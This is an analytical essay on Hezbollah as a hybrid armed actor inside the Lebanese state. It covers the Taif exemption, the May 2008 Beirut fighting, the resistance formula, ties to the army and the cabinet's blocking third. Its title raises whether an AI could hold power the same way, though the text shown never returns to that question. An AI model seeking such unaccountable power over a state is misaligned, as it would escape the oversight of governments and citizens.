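# Hybrid actors inside recognized states: Hezbollah in Lebanon, and whether an AI could hold power in the same way

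## What a hybrid actor is, and the Lebanese state it grew in

A hybrid actor is an armed movement that draws on a state's offices and resources while keeping forces and policies the state does not control. The usual example is Hezbollah, a Shia Muslim movement that emerged in Lebanon in 1982, after Israel invaded the country. Hezbollah has sat in parliament since the 1990s and first entered the cabinet in 2005. It also keeps its own army and security service. Its patron, meaning an outside government that supplies it with money, weapons or protection, is Iran.

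Much thinking about states assumes an idea that goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, that the state holds a monopoly of force, meaning that only its own services may lawfully use organized violence. In this view, an armed group is either part of the state or a challenger to it. Hezbollah has fit neither category for most of its history, and Middle East researchers adopted the word "hybrid" to describe its position. They have since disagreed about how much the word explains.

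### The definition and its neighbours

The fullest statement of the idea is *Hybrid Actors*, a 2019 report by six researchers for the Century Foundation, an American think tank. They thought "nonstate actor" had become too broad a term for the militias, parties and brigades then fighting from Libya to Iraq. A hybrid actor, in their account, sometimes works with the state and sometimes competes with it. It seeks control over some spheres of the state's authority and leaves the rest alone. If it survives for many years, it tends to acquire fiefdoms inside the state, and it builds parallel structures outside the law's reach. It also cultivates a constituency of people who depend on it, support it and would resist its removal, and it gives them protection, services and ideological guidance.

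The report places groups along two measures. "Stateness" is the extent to which a group seeks to take on the functions of a state, and autonomy is its freedom to depart from its patron's orders. The report then examines what makes some hybrids last, and measures success by a group's longevity, influence, and ability to project military and political power. It finds that successful groups tend to have loyal constituents, durable relations with both the host state and the patron state, and a coherent ideology, preferably one that converges with the patron's. The report claims only a correlation. That caution is sensible because having a constituency is part of the definition of a hybrid, so it is unsurprising that the successful ones have loyal followers.

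The concept is easier to grasp next to the kinds of group that the authors want to keep apart from it.

| Kind of group | What it seeks from the host state | Who decides its policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid actor | A share of its authority and resources | Its own leaders, with a patron's support | Hezbollah (Lebanon) |
| Proxy | Room to operate | The patron | Kata'ib Hezbollah (Iraq) |
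| Ordinary party | Office, under the state's rules | Its own leaders | Amal (Lebanon) |
| Arm of the state | Pay and orders | The regime | National Defence Forces (Syria) |
| Would-be state | Its destruction and replacement | Its own leaders | Islamic State (Iraq and Syria) |

Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, shows why stateness alone cannot determine whether an actor is hybrid. It taxed, policed and judged the people under it, which puts it near the top of that scale. Yet a Good Authority article published later in 2019, by three of the report's authors, found very few hybrid qualities in it. Islamic State neither had nor wanted a working relationship with an existing state. A hybrid therefore belongs somewhere in the middle of the scale, doing much of what states do while leaving a government in place to do the rest.

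Kata'ib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia separate from the Lebanese movement despite the name, is harder to classify. The 2019 report gives it as an example of a classic proxy. But according to *Kata'ib Hezbollah*, Mapping Militants' profile of the group, it belongs to the Popular Mobilization Forces, an umbrella of militias that the Iraqi state recognizes and pays. Its leaders hold seats on the commission that runs the umbrella, nominally under the prime minister's office. On paper, that is a more regular place in the state than Hezbollah has, since the Lebanese constitution makes no provision for auxiliary forces. The proxy label comes from the group's ties to Iran. According to the same profile, the group has pledged loyalty to Iran's supreme leader, Iran's Revolutionary Guards pay for many of its operations, and some analysts call it a de facto branch of the Guards.

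So a group can hold official posts and still be a proxy if its orders come from abroad. But Hezbollah does not easily pass the autonomy test either. Levitt (2021), in *Hezbollah's Regional Activities in Support of Iran's Proxy Networks*, describes a group with several allegiances whose conduct in the region reflects increasingly close alignment with Iran rather than Lebanon's interests. If autonomy means independence in foreign policy, the two groups may differ less than their labels suggest.

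*Development trajectories of hybrid coercive organisations*, a 2018 paper from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, offers a rival framework that treats a patron's hold over an armed group as a matter of degree. The hold depends on how united the patron is, how closely it controls the group, whether the group could find another patron, how valuable the support is, and how strong the group's power base is at home. Hezbollah and Kata'ib Hezbollah look broadly similar on most of these. Hezbollah stands out for its large Lebanese following, which it built over decades and whose opinion its leaders have to consider. When they sent fighters into Syria's civil war, against fellow Muslims, they had to produce a new justification (that Sunni extremists would come for Lebanon next), and Clingendael judges that this argument lost them support outside the Shia community. A pure proxy would have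 fewer people at home to persuade. On this reading, the difference between a hybrid and a proxy depends more on the group's following at home than on how often it refuses its patron, and a proxy that built up such a following could become a hybrid.

Few groups are clear hybrids. The 2019 report contains seven case studies, and Kısacık (2023) goes through the verdicts in a review of the full book. Islamic State does not fit. The regime controlled Syria's National Defence Forces too tightly. Amal became a party, the Iraqi Awakening (a movement of Sunni militias that worked with American troops) ended as those troops withdrew, and Iraq's Kurdish parties are a special case because they have a regional government of their own. That leaves Hezbollah and the Popular Mobilization Forces, and Iran backs both, or at least much of the second. Kısacık objects that the report bases its definition mainly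 on groups linked to Iran, which seems fair. The report expects the definition to apply elsewhere, including in Colombia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but its case studies come only from Lebanon, Syria and Iraq and cannot show whether it does. Kısacık also warns that much of the military literature applies "hybrid actor" to states too, when they use hybrid tactics, so a reader who moves between the two literatures can easily confuse the two meanings.

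### Lebanon's shared state

Lebanon recognizes eighteen religious sects, none of which is a majority. Its system of sectarian power-sharing divides public office among them. By a convention dating from 1943, the president is a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. A cabinet must include all the major sects for the Lebanese to regard it as legitimate, although no rule fixes how many ministers each sect gets, as Khatib (2021) explains in *How Hezbollah holds sway over the Lebanese state*, a study for the London institute Chatham House. The civil service also has sectarian quotas.

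Below the top offices, the leaders of each community place their own people in public posts, a custom known in Arabic as *muhasasa*, or allotment. Calculli (2025), in *Mimetic hedging*, a study of how Hezbollah has survived its enemies, argues that this is more than corruption because it fills the army, the police and the intelligence services with officials who hold rival ideas of what the state is for. A government in Beirut that wants to move against one community's leaders has to act through institutions where those leaders have allies.

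Lebanese governments had tolerated private armies before Hezbollah. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) traces this practice to the brief civil war of 1958, which the sectarian parties fought with their own weapons, and then to the late 1960s, when those parties began arming seriously and the Palestine Liberation Organization gained an official sanctuary on Lebanese soil. The authorities discreetly tolerated both developments. A much longer civil war followed, from 1975 to 1990.

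The Taif Agreement, which Lebanese deputies negotiated in the Saudi city of Taif in 1989, formally ended that war. It provided for disbanding all militias, Lebanese and foreign, and strengthening the national army. It also committed Lebanon to take every step necessary to free its territory from Israel, which still occupied part of the south. The agreement did not mention Hezbollah, but Lebanese governments used the clause on Israel to give the movement an exceptional status. Syria, whose troops remained in Lebanon until 2005, helped them do so.

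### From the 1985 manifesto to the cabinet

Hezbollah began among people whom this system had served badly. The state's development programmes had often neglected southern Lebanon, where a large share of the Shia live, and Hezbollah presented its social work there as restoring dignity to a neglected community. Its attacks on Israeli forces earned it respect well beyond the Shia. Its 1985 manifesto, an open letter, set the aim of replacing the Lebanese state with an Islamic one, and it denounced the Taif Agreement of October 1989 as a conspiracy to strangle the Islamic resistance.

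By 1992 Hezbollah had agreed to work partly within Taif's terms. It ran in that year's parliamentary elections, the first since the war, and in municipal elections later in the 1990s. It stayed out of the cabinet for another thirteen years, as part of a policy of keeping its distance from the sectarian system. Two events ended that policy. Israel withdrew from the south in May 2000, and with the occupation over, many Lebanese expected the movement to hand its weapons to the state. Then in 2005 the former prime minister Rafic Hariri was assassinated, huge protests against Syria's presence followed, and the Syrian army left. Hezbollah joined Fouad Siniora's government that year. Calculli calls the move tactical, and reports that the party feared betrayal by a government it did not belong to.

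Hezbollah entered office in alliance with Amal, a Shia party under Nabih Berri that it had fought during the civil war. Amal also started as a militia, in the same community and in similar circumstances, but the Century Foundation's study says that it has since moved beyond hybridity into formal political life. The study attributes the difference to the varying pressures on the two groups, and Calculli's account suggests what some of these were. Amal had long taken part in the sectarian system and had its own claim on the posts allotted to the Shia. Berri became speaker of parliament in 1992. Before 2005, Hezbollah drew its strength from religious institutions that Iran funded and that ran parallel to the patronage networks on which other leaders depended. Amal's leaders could get most of what they wanted through public office, whereas Hezbollah had an income and an army that did not depend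 on holding office, so joining the state gave it no reason to give them up.

Khatib and Calculli disagree about whether Hezbollah gave up its aim of an Islamic state. Khatib argues that it did, because it came to see that in a country of eighteen sects, none of them a majority, no community can impose its ideology on the others and expect to keep power. Calculli argues that Hezbollah only postponed the project. She calls the movement a prudent utopian that behaves like a normal party to protect an ideological project for which the time is not yet right.

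Some evidence supports Calculli. When peace came, the party changed its motto from "Islamic revolution in Lebanon" to "Islamic resistance in Lebanon", which hid the old goal without renouncing it. In its first election programme, the party promised to work with the state but did not formally recognize it. Hassan Nasrallah, who became secretary-general in 1992, refused the name "political party" that year and called Hezbollah a jihadi movement. But the leaders made these statements while explaining a change of course to their own followers, so the statements are better evidence of reluctance than of a plan that has lasted three decades. Calculli also cites May 2008, when Hezbollah's fighters occupied central Beirut after the government tried to close down its private telephone network. She thinks this revealed the movement's real aim. Yet Hezbollah came out of the crisis with a veto in cabinet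 (the "blocking third" of seats) and withdrew its men, which is odd for a group waiting for a chance to take over. Calculli could reply that the moment was still wrong, but she could explain almost any act of restraint that way, which weakens her theory. Khatib's reason has the advantage of holding whatever the leaders privately hope for.

### Power without responsibility

Khatib argues more broadly that the hybrid position suits Hezbollah better than control of the state would. She starts in the 1990s, when Hezbollah's standing outside the Shia community rested on fighting the Israeli occupation, so its influence would end when Israel left. It could have joined the Lebanese political class, as Amal had, but then it would have lost what set it apart. It chose to stay partly inside the state and partly outside it. Khatib calls it hybrid because people see it as an actor from outside the state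 and it takes no orders from the state, yet the state grants it legitimacy for supposedly helping to defend the country. From 2008, successive cabinets put this legitimacy in writing by including the resistance formula in their programmes.

When Khatib wrote in 2021, Hezbollah had the military strength to seize Lebanon outright, and no other party had a militia that could rival it. She gives three reasons why it didn't. The other communities would not have accepted a seizure and would probably have looked for foreign patrons to arm them, which meant another civil war. Western governments, many of which list Hezbollah as a terrorist organization, would have treated Lebanon as a pariah and cut off the aid on which its economy depended. Hezbollah would also have become answerable for electricity, jobs and bank deposits in a state that had no real capacity to deliver them. Remaining a hybrid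 gave it what Khatib calls "power without responsibility", because it could steer the state and leave the government to answer for the results.

Of these reasons, the prospect of civil war and the loss of aid are obstacles that would explain why Hezbollah *could not* rule Lebanon even if it wanted to. Only the escape from public demands makes the hybrid position attractive in itself. Khatib writes in one place that Hezbollah had to become a hybrid actor and in another that hybrid status is ideal for it. If the obstacles fell away, a movement would take more of the state if it had been hybrid only by necessity, but would have reason to stop short if it preferred to be hybrid.

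Clingendael's framework leans towards the first expectation. It sorts the dealings between governments and hybrid groups by the strength of each side. When both are strong, the government tends to co-opt the group, and when both are weak, they accommodate each other for a time. A strong government confronts a weak group. When the group is strong and the government weak, Clingendael expects the group to capture the state gradually by encroaching on the government's powers and infiltrating its key institutions. This can end in a new government that revives the state, or in a hollowed-out state that survives mainly as a channel for foreign relations. Lebanon in 2021 had a strong group and a weak government, and Khatib describes a great deal of infiltration. In her account, though, the process had a natural limit, because full capture would have destroyed much of what made the state worth holding.

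The mass protests that began in Lebanon in October 2019 partly test how much responsibility Hezbollah escaped. The article in Good Authority, written during the protests, called Hezbollah the essential guarantor of the country's political order and observed that its official share of the government was tiny, which left few ways to hold it to account. This supports the thesis, but Khatib reports that the protesters blamed Hezbollah along with the rest of the political class for corruption and mismanagement. Its position protected it from formal accountability, such as dismissal or parliamentary scrutiny, much better than from public anger. Khatib drew on field trips and interviews between 2005 and 2020, and many of her sources on the security services are anonymous. The thesis is therefore better supported on Hezbollah's formal position, which is a matter of public record, than on its covert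 methods or motives.

### The objection from two of the concept's authors

A few years after the 2019 report, two of its six authors, Cambanis and Mansour, questioned their own idea in a published dialogue titled *Look at the State, Not the Hybrid Actors*. Mansour argues that hybridity blurred the line between state and nonstate *groups* but kept the line between state and nonstate *arenas*. A group counts as hybrid if it is partly inside the state, which the concept equates with formal institutions such as ministries, parliament and the army. In several Middle Eastern countries, Mansour argues, these institutions have limited social power, and political parties or other bodies outside the government hold the real state power. Cambanis gives the example of Iraq, where little-known militia commanders often matter far more than the prime minister, the president or the speaker. On this view,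 an armed group that uses both cabinet seats and backroom deals is doing what every serious contender in that country does, so the term "hybrid" doesn't distinguish it from the others, and we need to explain the kind of state in which everyone has to compete this way.

Mansour had been moving towards this position for some time. A January 2021 article in War on the Rocks summarizes his earlier case against the "neo-Weberian" idea of the state, which he thought had never matched politics in the region and had prejudiced Western governments against dealing with groups that did not fit it. Cambanis suggests that the New York Police Department, with its 35,000 officers and its loose place under a city government, is conceptually a similar type of institution to Iraq's Popular Mobilization Forces, though he grants that the match is inexact. The comparison does show that official forces elsewhere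 have mixed origins too, since some American police departments descend from private slave patrols. But it leaves out command. New York's mayor appoints the police commissioner and can dismiss him, a power no Lebanese prime minister has ever had over Hezbollah's commanders.

Still, evidence from Lebanon supports much of the objection. Khatib writes that all the ruling parties exercise power mainly by informal means, even inside state institutions, and that they all treat ministries as a source of income. Hezbollah did these things more systematically and with more force behind it, but it did not invent them. She concludes that Hezbollah is both a product of the Lebanese political system and a cause of its weakness, and that sanctions on the group will not be enough while the system stays as it is.

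Ahram (2021), in *Hybrid Security Governance and the Search for the State*, builds on the same idea but applies the word "hybrid" to a country's whole security order, in which official forces coexist with militias, tribes and warlords. He sees Lebanon as the forerunner of what later happened in Iraq, Yemen, Syria and Libya. He expects states there to recede into largely symbolic roles and advises outside powers to deal directly with whoever governs on the ground. He admits that the surveys he cites are hard to square with that advice. Lebanese who rely on sectarian connections for welfare and protection still overwhelmingly call themselves "Lebanese first". In Yemen, where the state has collapsed much further, 46 percent of respondents wanted the state alone to provide security, though only 36 percent wanted this for their own region.

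Those answers also bear on Mansour's objection. Formal institutions may hold little power and still matter a great deal, because citizens continue to expect things from them and foreign governments send them aid and sign agreements with them. Hezbollah spent years acquiring cabinet seats and a written endorsement of its weapons, which would have been wasted effort if the formal state did not matter. Khatib's thesis also depends on a formal state, because someone has to bear the responsibility that Hezbollah avoids.

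The concept is still useful for describing a relationship in which the leaders of an armed organization can use a state's authority, but nobody who holds office in that state can give them orders. This relationship can exist to different degrees, and it can end, as it did for Amal. The concept does not explain how the relationship came about, and Mansour and Cambanis are right to look for that explanation in the host state. Sorting groups into fixed types has worked less well, as the case of Kata'ib Hezbollah suggests, and the Century Foundation itself seems to have moved away from this. *Beyond the Axis*, the think tank's 2026 report on armed groups allied with Iran, uses a "capability ladder" to judge which of them might grow into something like Hezbollah, and its summary goes back to calling such groups "nonstate actors".

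## How the Lebanese state came to permit a private army

Hezbollah's exemption from the Taif Agreement's order to disarm was at first based on an interpretation of the text, and Lebanese governments found new justifications for it when the old ones weakened. The exemption became official cabinet policy in August 2008, three months after Hezbollah's fighters took over much of West Beirut.

### The exception to Taif

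The Taif Agreement gave the militias six months to hand their weapons to the state. *Hezbollah weapons*, a 2023 L'Orient Today article on the dispute over the text, also quotes a separate chapter in which Lebanon promised to do everything necessary to free its land. That chapter lists extending state control, sending the national army to the border and strengthening the United Nations force in the south, but does not use the word "resistance".

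Disarmament started late because Lebanon had no national unity government until December 1990. Parliament then set a deadline of 30 April 1991. According to Peace Accords Matrix's *Paramilitary Groups*, a year-by-year record of how Lebanon carried out the peace agreement's terms on militias, three of the largest militias (the Christian Lebanese Forces, the mainly Druze Progressive Socialist Party and Amal) asked the state to take on more than 36,000 of their members. The government first offered to absorb 16,000, half of them Christian and half Muslim, and in May it settled on 20,000, who could volunteer for the army and police. Hezbollah, however, kept its weapons with the government's consent. The South Lebanon Army, a militia that Israel backed in the occupied zone, refused to disband, which must have made it harder to ask Hezbollah to disarm first.

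Hezbollah and its allies say that Taif's order to disband applied only to civil war militias, and that Hezbollah was not one. They also read its promise to do everything necessary to free the land as covering armed resistance by a movement outside the army. The first argument is hard to square with Hezbollah's fierce fighting against Amal between 1988 and 1990. The second leaves out the steps listed after the promise, all of which fall to the state or the UN. Talal Husseini, a researcher whose brother helped draft the agreement, told L'Orient Today that Taif allows liberation by all available means but gives no single party the right to build a parallel force. A former minister, speaking anonymously, told the newspaper that the interpretation "fluctuates according to politics". That seems right, since Hezbollah denounced Taif in 1989, but by 2023 the head of its parliamentary bloc was saying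 that anyone who rejected the resistance rejected Taif.

Khatib writes that in the 1990s the Syrian regime made sure Hezbollah could operate freely and in coordination with the Lebanese army. Most Lebanese could accept this arrangement because its purpose was to resist Israel's occupation of the south.

### Shebaa Farms and Resolution 1559

Hezbollah's purpose of resisting Israeli occupation should have lapsed in May 2000, when Israel withdrew from Lebanon. The UN Secretary-General reported that Israel had fully met the Security Council's 1978 demand to withdraw, and the Council accepted his report unanimously. The Lebanese government and Hezbollah replied that the occupation was not over, because Israel still held the Shebaa Farms, a disputed area on the southern border. Lebanon claims the area, but according to Khatib some residents say it is Syrian.

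Shebaa Farms was a useful reason for keeping an army because Lebanon could not settle the matter alone. Syria would have to agree on where the border ran, and Israel would have to leave. The United Nations' *Eighth semi-annual report of the Secretary-General* (October 2008) recorded no significant progress on marking the border, and it was still unmarked when Khatib wrote in 2021. The grievance against Israel did have a real basis. The same UN report describes Israel's continued occupation of the northern part of Ghajar, a border village, and its regular flights through Lebanese airspace as violations of Lebanese sovereignty.

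The Security Council challenged the exemption in September 2004 with Resolution 1559, which France and the United States introduced. The resolution called for all remaining foreign forces to leave Lebanon and for the "disbanding and disarmament of all Lebanese and non-Lebanese militias". Nine members voted for it, none voted against, and six abstained, several because they regarded the matter as Lebanon's internal affair.

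Lebanon's envoy, Mohamad Issa, asked the Security Council to drop the resolution, according to the United Nations' official summary of the meeting, *Security Council declares support for free, fair presidential election in Lebanon* (2004). He said Lebanon had no militias, only a national resistance that would remain for as long as Israel did. He added that Lebanon itself decided on the presence and size of this force, according to the country's needs.

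If that had been true, Hezbollah would have been something like an auxiliary under government command, and the state would have kept its monopoly of force. But no Lebanese government commanded Hezbollah that way. Issa's government also may not have been speaking freely. The American ambassador told the same meeting that Syria had just forced Lebanon's cabinet and parliament to amend the constitution and extend the president's term. Syrian pressure cannot fully explain the exemption, however, because the exemption continued after the Syrian army left in 2005.

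### May 2008

From 2005 the March 14 coalition, which opposed Syria, held the majority in parliament. According to the International Crisis Group's *Lebanon: Hizbollah's Weapons Turn Inward*, written during the 2008 crisis, March 14 and Hezbollah had an unwritten understanding. March 14 complained about Hezbollah's weapons but took no practical step against them, and Hezbollah promised to use them only against Israel.

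Fouad Siniora's cabinet departed from this understanding on 6 May 2008. It removed the head of security at Beirut airport, Wafiq Shuqayr. March 14 had accused him of letting Hezbollah use cameras and listening devices to watch a runway that officials used. The cabinet also declared Hezbollah's private telephone network illegal and unconstitutional. Hezbollah had recently extended the network, and March 14 leaders feared that Hezbollah or Syria would use it to spy on people inside Lebanon.

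The Washington Institute's *Showdown between Hizballah and Beirut* reports that Hassan Nasrallah denied any link with Shuqayr and said the government's announcement amounted to a declaration of open war. His defense of the network, at least, had a serious military basis. Hezbollah believed that secure telephones had protected its commanders during the 2006 war with Israel, and Nasrallah pointed out that an official Israeli inquiry into that war had recommended destroying Hezbollah's command and control system.

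A trade union close to the opposition had called a general strike over wages for 7 May. Hezbollah and its allies used the day to block the airport and the main roads. After Nasrallah gave a press conference, the protest turned into a planned military operation. Hezbollah, Amal and some smaller groups took West Beirut from supporters of the Future Movement, the main Sunni party, in less than twelve hours. One resident of a Sunni district told the Crisis Group that its defenders had only pistols. The captured area included the prime minister's headquarters and the homes of several March 14 leaders. The army guarded these buildings but stayed out of the fighting, largely because it feared that its soldiers would divide by sect. Hezbollah later handed some of the neighbourhoods over to the army.

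Fighting then spread to the Druze areas of Mount Lebanon and to Tripoli in the north. Most of the deaths came outside the capital, after the West Beirut offensive had ended. Both sides attacked civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon* (2008) describes how opposition gunmen fired a rocket-propelled grenade towards a car in Beirut, killing a 59-year-old woman and her son as they tried to flee. In the northern town of Halba, pro-government gunmen beat wounded fighters from a party allied with Hezbollah.

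Counts of the dead vary with the period they cover. Lebanese police had recorded 65 dead and 200 wounded by mid-May, and the UN later reported 69 dead and over 180 wounded in the fighting up to 14 May. Reuters had reported over 80 dead by that date. Human Rights Watch's follow-up report, *Lebanon* (2009), lists at least 71 dead in the first two weeks, including at least 14 civilians. Clashes over the next three months killed about 40 more. Human Rights Watch found only one indictment for any of the killings.

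In mid-May the cabinet withdrew its decisions to remove Shuqayr and to investigate the telephone network. An Arab League delegation led by Qatar arranged a truce and brought the Lebanese leaders to Doha, where they reached a settlement on 21 May. It made the army's commander, Michel Suleiman, president and provided for a new electoral law and a unity government in which Hezbollah and its allies would hold a blocking third of the seats. The leaders also promised not to use weapons in internal conflicts and to discuss a national defence strategy.

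Sunni politicians called the operation a coup. The Crisis Group disagreed, because Hezbollah had left the government in place when it could have overthrown it, and had demanded only that the two decisions be reversed and negotiations resume. The briefing quotes a senior opposition official who said in September 2007 that a party which seized power by force would have every other community against it. The official was on Hezbollah's side, but the remark was made months before the crisis, which makes it harder to dismiss as an excuse made up afterwards. There is also little sign that Iran, Hezbollah's patron, restrained it. Paul Salem of the Carnegie Endowment observed that week that Iran had not stepped in to stop the violence, although it had done so during a similar escalation in December 2006.

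Hezbollah lost much of its standing as a national movement through the operation. Its fighters and Amal's insulted Sunni religious symbols and hung portraits of Syria's president. Hezbollah's main Christian ally, the Free Patriotic Movement, found the alliance harder to defend. But Lebanese politicians could no longer assume that Hezbollah would accept restrictions on its military apparatus to avoid a sectarian fight, as March 14 seems to have assumed on 6 May.

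### The resistance formula

On 4 August 2008, the unity government adopted its ministerial statement, the programme a new cabinet submits to parliament for a vote of confidence. According to the draft quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Lebanese gov't allows Hizbullah to 'liberate occupied land'*, the statement affirmed the right of Lebanon, "its people, army and resistance", to liberate or recover the Shebaa Farms, the nearby Kfar Shuba hills and the Lebanese part of Ghajar. Politicians usually shorten this resistance formula to "the army, the people and the resistance". Parliament approved the programme by 100 votes to five, with two abstentions, as IslamWeb's *Hezbollah backed over Shebaa farms* (2008) reported.

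Four Christian ministers asked for the clause to say that the resistance would act "under the auspices of the government", according to Trend's *Lebanese cabinet approves policy statement that supports Hezbollah* (2008). These words would have given the state at least a formal claim to decide when and how Hezbollah fought. The cabinet left them out, and the four ministers registered their reservations but did not block the text.

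Khatib's main criticism of the formula is that it gave Hezbollah a right to bear arms without any duties. This is very nearly correct, though the introduction to the same statement (translated in Foreign Policy Blogs, 2008) repeats the promise made at Doha that nobody would resort to weapons whatever the conflict. That is a duty of a kind, but it applied to every party and came with no means of enforcement. The Crisis Group had proposed a stricter declaration in May that would accept the resistance as a temporary arrangement, limit its weapons to defence against foreign attack and expressly bar their use at home. Hezbollah got the acceptance, but the question of limits was left to the talks on a defence strategy, which opened that September.

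The next cabinet kept the clause in November 2009, again over objections from some ministers in the majority, as Al Arabiya's *Lebanon gives Hezbollah right to attack Israel* reported. The cabinet also promised to work towards agreement on a defence strategy. The Long War Journal (2009) quotes the 2009 wording, which covers the defence of the country "against any aggression" as well as the recovery of the three disputed areas. Unlike a right to recover Shebaa Farms, a right to resist any aggression would not end if Israel gave the land back. Hezbollah later invoked this broader right to justify fighting jihadists in Syria, even though Lebanon's official policy was to stay out of that war.

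Khatib calls the 2008 statement a de facto change to the constitution. Husseini and the political scientist Wissam Laham say that ministerial statements bind nobody, and they seem to have the better legal argument, since a later cabinet can adopt a different policy. One did so in August 2025, when it approved an end to all armed presence outside the state, as Al Majalla's *Hezbollah and the end of the militia era* recounts. Khatib's description works better as an account of the politics, because the formula kept the resistance separate from the army, so the usual programmes for disarming fighters and bringing them into regular forces did not apply to it. Her claim that 2008 was the turning point needs some qualification. The Free Patriotic Movement says that governments had been endorsing the resistance since 1991, and Issa's speech to the Security Council shows that at least one had done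 so well before the formula existed.

The endorsement also carried a risk for Lebanon. Israeli officials told The Jerusalem Post that once the cabinet had approved the clause, nobody could deny that the Lebanese government was accountable for what Hezbollah did.

### Two armies in one country

*Hybridizing Security* (Sayigh and Ardemagni, 2018) describes national armies and armed groups in Lebanon, Syria, Iraq and Yemen as coexisting and cooperating while still competing. An incident in August 2008 had elements of all three. Sixteen days after parliament approved the resistance formula, gunfire hit a Lebanese army helicopter over hills in the south and killed First Lieutenant Samer Hanna. The army could not fly safely over part of its own country, but Hezbollah admitted responsibility and wanted good relations with the army enough to hand one of its members to the courts.

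Most of the contact was more routine. According to Khatib, Hezbollah coordinated regularly with the army's command, and during the Syrian war its fighters crossed the border every day without army checks. Hezbollah also prepared young Shia men for the military academy, and many of them rose to important posts while Syria dominated Lebanon. She says it later used its power in government to influence appointments in Beirut's southern suburb, the south and the Bekaa valley, where it most needed freedom to operate.

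Khatib describes similar influence over the security services. General Security, the agency that handles border crossings and identity documents, traditionally had a Maronite director. She says Hezbollah lobbied for a Shia director, and that the agency came under Hezbollah's de facto oversight in 2011, when Abbas Ibrahim took over. Hezbollah also had a liaison office, Unit 927, which made monthly payments to cooperative officials in the army and General Security. Another office, Unit 900, ran informants inside state institutions.

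Many of these details rest on thin published evidence. For the influence on army appointments, Khatib cites one interview with an unnamed army officer. For General Security, the informants and the payments, each of her notes cites an interview with an unnamed security officer. She says she checked each source's account against other information and cites only the most recent main source, so she may well have had more evidence than her notes show, but readers cannot check it. Hezbollah's control of General Security is therefore a judgement about events that were not public, although Ibrahim's appointment to the agency is on the public record.

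The 2017 battle of Arsal, near the Syrian border, is the best-known case of the two forces fighting on the same side. Hezbollah intervened alongside the army against jihadists who had crossed from Syria, and presented the result as a victory for the formula. The Iranian news agency Tasnim wrote that the battle had shown the extent of Hezbollah's influence in Lebanon's military and political institutions, though an Iranian outlet had every reason to say so. The battle still helped Hezbollah argue that the army needed it against enemies other than Israel.

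Khatib goes further and argues that Hezbollah can keep its special status only if the army remains too weak to defend the country alone. She cites no source for this, so it is best read as an inference. It makes sense as a point about justification, because an army that could deter Israel would remove Hezbollah's best argument for that status. It does not show that Hezbollah keeps the army weak. Khatib's evidence on that point is mostly about Syria, whose occupation left the army poorly equipped until 2005. The fighting in May 2008 suggests that equipment was not the only problem, since the army stayed out because it might have split along sectarian lines, and better weapons would not have changed that.

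Outsiders could only estimate the size of Hezbollah's forces, and the figures from before the 2024 war differ widely. Nasrallah claimed 100,000 trained fighters in October 2021, in a speech warning a rival Christian party against starting a civil war. In 2022, the CIA's *World Factbook* estimated that Hezbollah had up to 45,000 fighters, including reservists, and more than 150,000 rockets and missiles. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated the arsenal at 120,000 to 200,000 in early 2024. Nasrallah's figure was meant to frighten opponents at home and is probably the least reliable of these estimates.

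### Hezbollah's case and the reply

Hezbollah defends keeping its arms first by citing its record against Israel. Israel occupied part of the south until 2000, the Lebanese state could not force it out, and Hezbollah did much of the fighting before it withdrew. Israel still holds land that Lebanon claims, and the Lebanese army has been unable to keep Israeli aircraft out of the country's airspace. Hezbollah's allies also argue that the movement is effective because it is separate from the state. Nasser Qandil, a former member of parliament close to Syria, argued in 2008 that Israeli intelligence had failed to penetrate Hezbollah in the 2006 war because a loyal society and a private telephone network protected it. He said that merging that network with the state's would expose it to Israeli surveillance.

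This argument is strong for the years of occupation, and reasonable as a case for keeping some force in the south that Israel would have to take seriously. It is much weaker on who should command that force. Even the Free Patriotic Movement, which has defended the principle of resistance, called in 2023 for a defence strategy that would include all existing forces and respect the state's sovereignty. It did so after a Hezbollah truck loaded with munitions overturned in Kahaleh, outside Beirut, and one of the Movement's supporters died in the violence that followed.

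Critics respond to the record of 2000 by pointing to 2008, when Hezbollah turned its arms on other Lebanese after promising for years that it never would. Nasrallah replied that the movement was "defending our weapons with our weapons" and had acted only because the government had attacked the resistance. But the government had only transferred one officer and questioned the legality of a telephone network, which are ordinary things for a cabinet to do. If such measures count as an attack on the resistance, the right to fight Israel also becomes a right to stop any Lebanese government from regulating the force that fights. The events of 2008 also alienated some people who had sympathized with Hezbollah's war against Israel. A member of Jamaa Islamiyya, a Sunni Islamist party whose leader had urged the fighters to leave West Beirut for the sake of the resistance's honour, told the Crisis Group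 that the resistance was over and that his side would no longer let anything happen in its name.

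## How a minority party blocks and steers a government

Hezbollah won 13 of the 128 seats in parliament in 2009 and again in 2018, and it usually has two ministers. It could not have stopped a budget or an appointment on its own. Its veto came from constitutional rules that let a little over a third of the cabinet block the rest, and from allied parties that supplied the other ministers it needed.

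### The arithmetic of the blocking third

Articles 65 and 69 of the Lebanese constitution, which parliament amended in 1990 to carry out the Taif Agreement, set the thresholds for cabinet attendance, votes and resignation. The cabinet can meet only if two-thirds of its members attend. Ministers are meant to decide by consensus and to vote when that fails. A majority of those present can settle an ordinary matter, but a major one needs two-thirds of the whole cabinet. Major matters include war and peace, states of emergency, treaties, the budget, the electoral law and senior civil service appointments. A cabinet counts as having resigned once it loses more than a third of its original members.

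A cabinet of 30 needs two-thirds of its ministers, or 20, to meet or to pass a major decision such as a treaty, and it falls if it loses more than ten. Eleven ministers can therefore stop it from meeting by staying away, block a treaty by voting against it, or bring the cabinet down by resigning. Ten ministers can do none of these things, because the other 20 are enough. The blocking third is therefore 11 ministers in a cabinet of 30 and 9 in a cabinet of 24.

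To stop an ordinary decision, eleven ministers have to keep the cabinet from meeting or threaten to bring it down, because the majority can outvote them if they attend. Dakiki (2008), in *At last, Lebanese factions reach agreement*, wrote that such a minority could veto any government decision, which is true only in this indirect sense.

In November 2006, Hezbollah tried to block the cabinet without having enough ministers to do so. The five Shia ministers and one Christian ally resigned from Fouad Siniora's cabinet of 24 as it prepared to approve an international tribunal for the killers of Rafic Hariri. Six resignations were three too few to bring the cabinet down. The opposition declared the cabinet illegitimate because it no longer had any Shia members, but Siniora stayed in office.

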